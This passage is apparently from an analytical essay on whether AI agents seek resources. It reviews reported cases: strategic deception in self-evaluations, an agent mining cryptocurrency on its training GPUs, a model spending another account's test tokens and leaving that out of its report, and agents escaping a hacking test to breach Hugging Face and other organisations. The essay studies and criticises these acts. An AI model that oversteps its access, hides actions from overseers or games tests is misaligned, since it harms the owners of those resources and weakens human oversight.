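The two results also apply to different AIs. Hopman and colleagues' low rates suggest that developers' current models mostly don't gather resources for goals of their own. But most proposed payments are for schemers, which have long-term goals by definition. *SchemeArena* gives some idea of how a model behaves once it has such a goal, though a goal in an experimenter's prompt may not work like one acquired in training.

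*Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* describes a small experiment in which GPT-5 evaluated itself and a team's $3 million budget could depend on the result. The experiment varied how much money was at stake. In one arm, the team got more money only if the model reported a score above 90%. The model deceived more often when more money was at stake, but never when the budget would stay the same or when it had no evidence that its report would affect the decision.

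Experimenters could adapt this design to measure a valuation gap by asking people to guess the amount of money or compute at which a model starts to lie, then finding the actual amount. In the current experiment, the money goes to a fictional team, and each condition has only 50 responses. GPT-5 responded to the size of a budget in a story, which doesn't show that it wanted the money.

### How the tendency changed during training

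Alparslan and colleagues examined whether an AI becomes more inclined to seek resources as training makes it better at reaching goals. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts and counted how often the answers contained reasoning associated with instrumental convergence.

| Stage of training | Share of answers with such reasoning |
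|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps into reinforcement learning | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning here meant rewarding the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. The rate rose early in this stage, then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger version of the model, the rate was also lower at the end of this stage, at 22.4%, down from 35.5% after learning from examples. More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make this kind of reasoning more common.

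The study measured only what the model wrote. The model had no tools, accounts or money, and another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether its answers expressed reasoning about matters such as avoiding shutdown, hacking computers or deceiving people. A model could describe how an AI would avoid being shut down without ever trying to do so, or write harmless answers and then behave badly once it had tools. None of the test's six categories covers acquiring money or compute, so the figures are even weaker evidence about concessions than about instrumental convergence in general.

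The judging is also uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of those at the peak, not much better than a coin toss. Alparslan and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the cap may have cut off more of the later copies' answers before they reached anything the judge would have counted.

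### ROME and the diverted GPUs

The clearest published case of an agent taking compute comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers where the team was training the agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. In fact, the agent had used some of the GPUs provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency and had contacted a machine outside the company's network.

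Nobody had asked for mining, and the software tasks in ROME's training don't normally require it. Mining converts compute into money, which is useful for many goals. This incident therefore looks more like open-ended acquisition than the others described here.

What the agent did with the proceeds would be much better evidence than the mining itself. An agent gathering money for later use would need to keep control of a wallet and eventually return to it or spend from it. Without signs of such a plan, the mining could have been one of the many actions an agent tries during reinforcement learning, some of which have no purpose. Intruders also often install mining software on other people's servers, and ROME's training text probably included many accounts of this. ROME could have started a mining program because that is what often comes next in such texts.

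The case doesn't show that ROME valued compute highly either. Mining on data-centre GPUs now generally earns less than the GPUs cost to rent. If mining was the best use ROME had for the processors, they were worth less to it than to Alibaba. But ROME didn't pay the rent, so it would have gained from any coins it mined while Alibaba bore the whole cost.

### The test cryptocurrency

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI had asked the model to update a trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Running code there requires a fee in test tokens, but the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend anyone's tokens. After failing to get free tokens from services that give them to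 developers, it searched 362 addresses until it found an account with enough to pay the fee.

Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the model's recorded reasoning about whether using the account was ethical. The model concluded that the tokens were effectively abandoned and had no value, so spending them was fine. It then finished the task and left the spending out of its final report.

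This is a clear case of an AI taking resources only for the task at hand. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that the model moved no tokens to another wallet and the account paid only the network's fees. The model controlled someone else's account and could have kept a reserve for future tasks, but apparently didn't.

The model may also have thought it had more permission than it did. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the instructions allowed it to put new code on the network if it couldn't find existing code that worked. Doing so always costs a fee. The model could have reasoned that permission to do the work included permission to pay for it, although that wouldn't entitle it to pay with someone else's tokens. It may have left the spending out of its report to conceal it, or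 because it thought the spending was too trivial to mention.

The incident is a small example of how market price can be a poor guide to what a resource is worth to an AI. The agent couldn't finish without the test tokens and had failed to get them in the usual way, so they were valuable to it even though they have no cash value and are normally free. It was in much the same position as the confined AI with no account and only one possible supplier. But the zero price was also part of the agent's excuse for taking the tokens. It might have refused to spend real money, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat a wallet with $1 million in it.

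### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. They reached private data and ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so they obtained compute as well as network access.

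The agents' immediate aim seems to have been a better result on the test. Fortune (2026) points out that they hadn't chosen their goal themselves, and that Hugging Face held a dataset of answers to that test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' reasoning and came to the slightly different view in August that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, the agents wanted access to help with the task they were given.

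Nevertheless, the breach shows that agents can acquire a lot of access in pursuit of a narrow task. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and they acquired an internet connection, other people's login details and the use of another company's machines to do better on one test. These would have been just as useful to an agent with larger aims, so a developer that sees an agent acquiring them can't easily tell whether its aims are narrow or large.

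OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and told them to hack, so it's unclear how much the breach reveals about their tendency to exceed the access they are given. A model that attacks computers during a hacking test may have misjudged where the test ended. But OpenAI hadn't told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and it calls their actions misaligned with the tasks it had assigned. In its technical report, OpenAI discusses the incident partly as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, and warns that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. Persistence helps make an agent worth paying for, but it also makes the agent more likely to find an unforeseen use for a network connection.

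The Next Web describes another incident, in which AI agents kept using a resource for longer. They edited a public German wiki over two months, sharing tactics on its pages and setting up backup pages when moderators began removing what they had written. By making backups, the agents were preparing for later use, which the other incidents show little sign of. But no single agent had to plan two months ahead, because each could have found the pages useful for its own task and left something there for the next agent.

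### How often it happens

These incidents are striking because people chose which ones to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases, as of June 2026, in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and concealed something. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the records, and METR thinks they were far from able to keep an unauthorised deployment running against a serious effort to shut it down. The list comes partly from METR's own tests and partly from what companies chose to publish, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. OpenAI likewise says its disclosures, 19 by mid-October, don't indicate how often its models misbehave.

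Few reports of such incidents include the total number of runs, and the available totals vary widely. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and The Next Web reports that an audit of 141,006 runs found these cases. Most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real organisation, so a rate of three in 141,006 would understate how often models break into one when they can reach it.

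The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with live internet access. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so about 8% of runs involved at least one. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be between 4% and 14%.

An unsanctioned action doesn't necessarily involve taking a resource, and the count alone doesn't show whether an agent was trying to finish a task or preparing for something else. An agent might also have misunderstood which parts of the internet it was allowed to use. But a developer considering network access as a concession can take the 8% as a warning about what agents sometimes do with a connection, even if the agents attach no special value to having one.

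The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* considers the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents together and describes a worrying convergence of behaviours, including unauthorised acquisition of resources. Instrumental convergence would predict similar behaviour in models from different companies. Such similarity would also be likely if the companies trained their models in similar ways, rewarding them for finishing difficult tasks, and then tested them on similar problems.

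### Whether the people who granted access foresaw its use

The argument for a valuation gap assumes that people count only the uses they can imagine. The ROME incident is the best example. The team had supplied GPUs for training, and even when the traffic looked like mining, it didn't consider mining by the agent among its first explanations. Suspecting an intruder was reasonable, since intruders were a far more common cause, but it shows that the team had overlooked a possible use of its GPUs.

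OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent the test tokens. It found the incident on 25 September while auditing earlier runs, then added protections to keep models off the internet in similar tests. These protections suggest that OpenAI hadn't considered what an agent with an internet connection and no money might do when faced with a small fee. The late discovery is weaker evidence of poor foresight, because a company can expect a kind of misbehaviour and still miss one instance of it.

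The evidence from the Hugging Face breach is mixed. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, so it foresaw some danger from network access. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it had already seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. It knew about the general problem but evidently did not expect hundreds of agents to join an attack on another company. A negotiator valuing a concession could likewise allow for unknown uses, but by much too little.

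Even researchers looking for unexpected behaviour can miss some of it. In two runs of *Instrumental Choices*, Kimi K2.6 interfered with the test environment in ways that the automatic scoring couldn't handle, and the researchers had to classify them as shortcuts by hand. In three other runs, the scoring recorded a shortcut that the later review didn't support. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had written every file in those environments, whereas a company that connects an AI to the internet knows far less about what the AI will find there.

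Reported incidents make people look worse at predicting what agents will do than they are. If a developer correctly expects an agent to misuse a connection, it withholds the connection, so there is no incident to report. Cases where a developer expects misuse that never happens also go unreported. None of the experimenters or companies appears to have recorded a forecast of what agents would do with their access, so we can't tell how often people predict correctly.

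Failing to foresee a use is also different from underestimating how much the agent values it. OpenAI didn't foresee that its model would take someone's test tokens. But the model might have given up very little for them in a negotiation, because an approved way to report the problem might have served it just as well. The same oversight would matter much more with an AI that had a long-term goal and a plan for the money.
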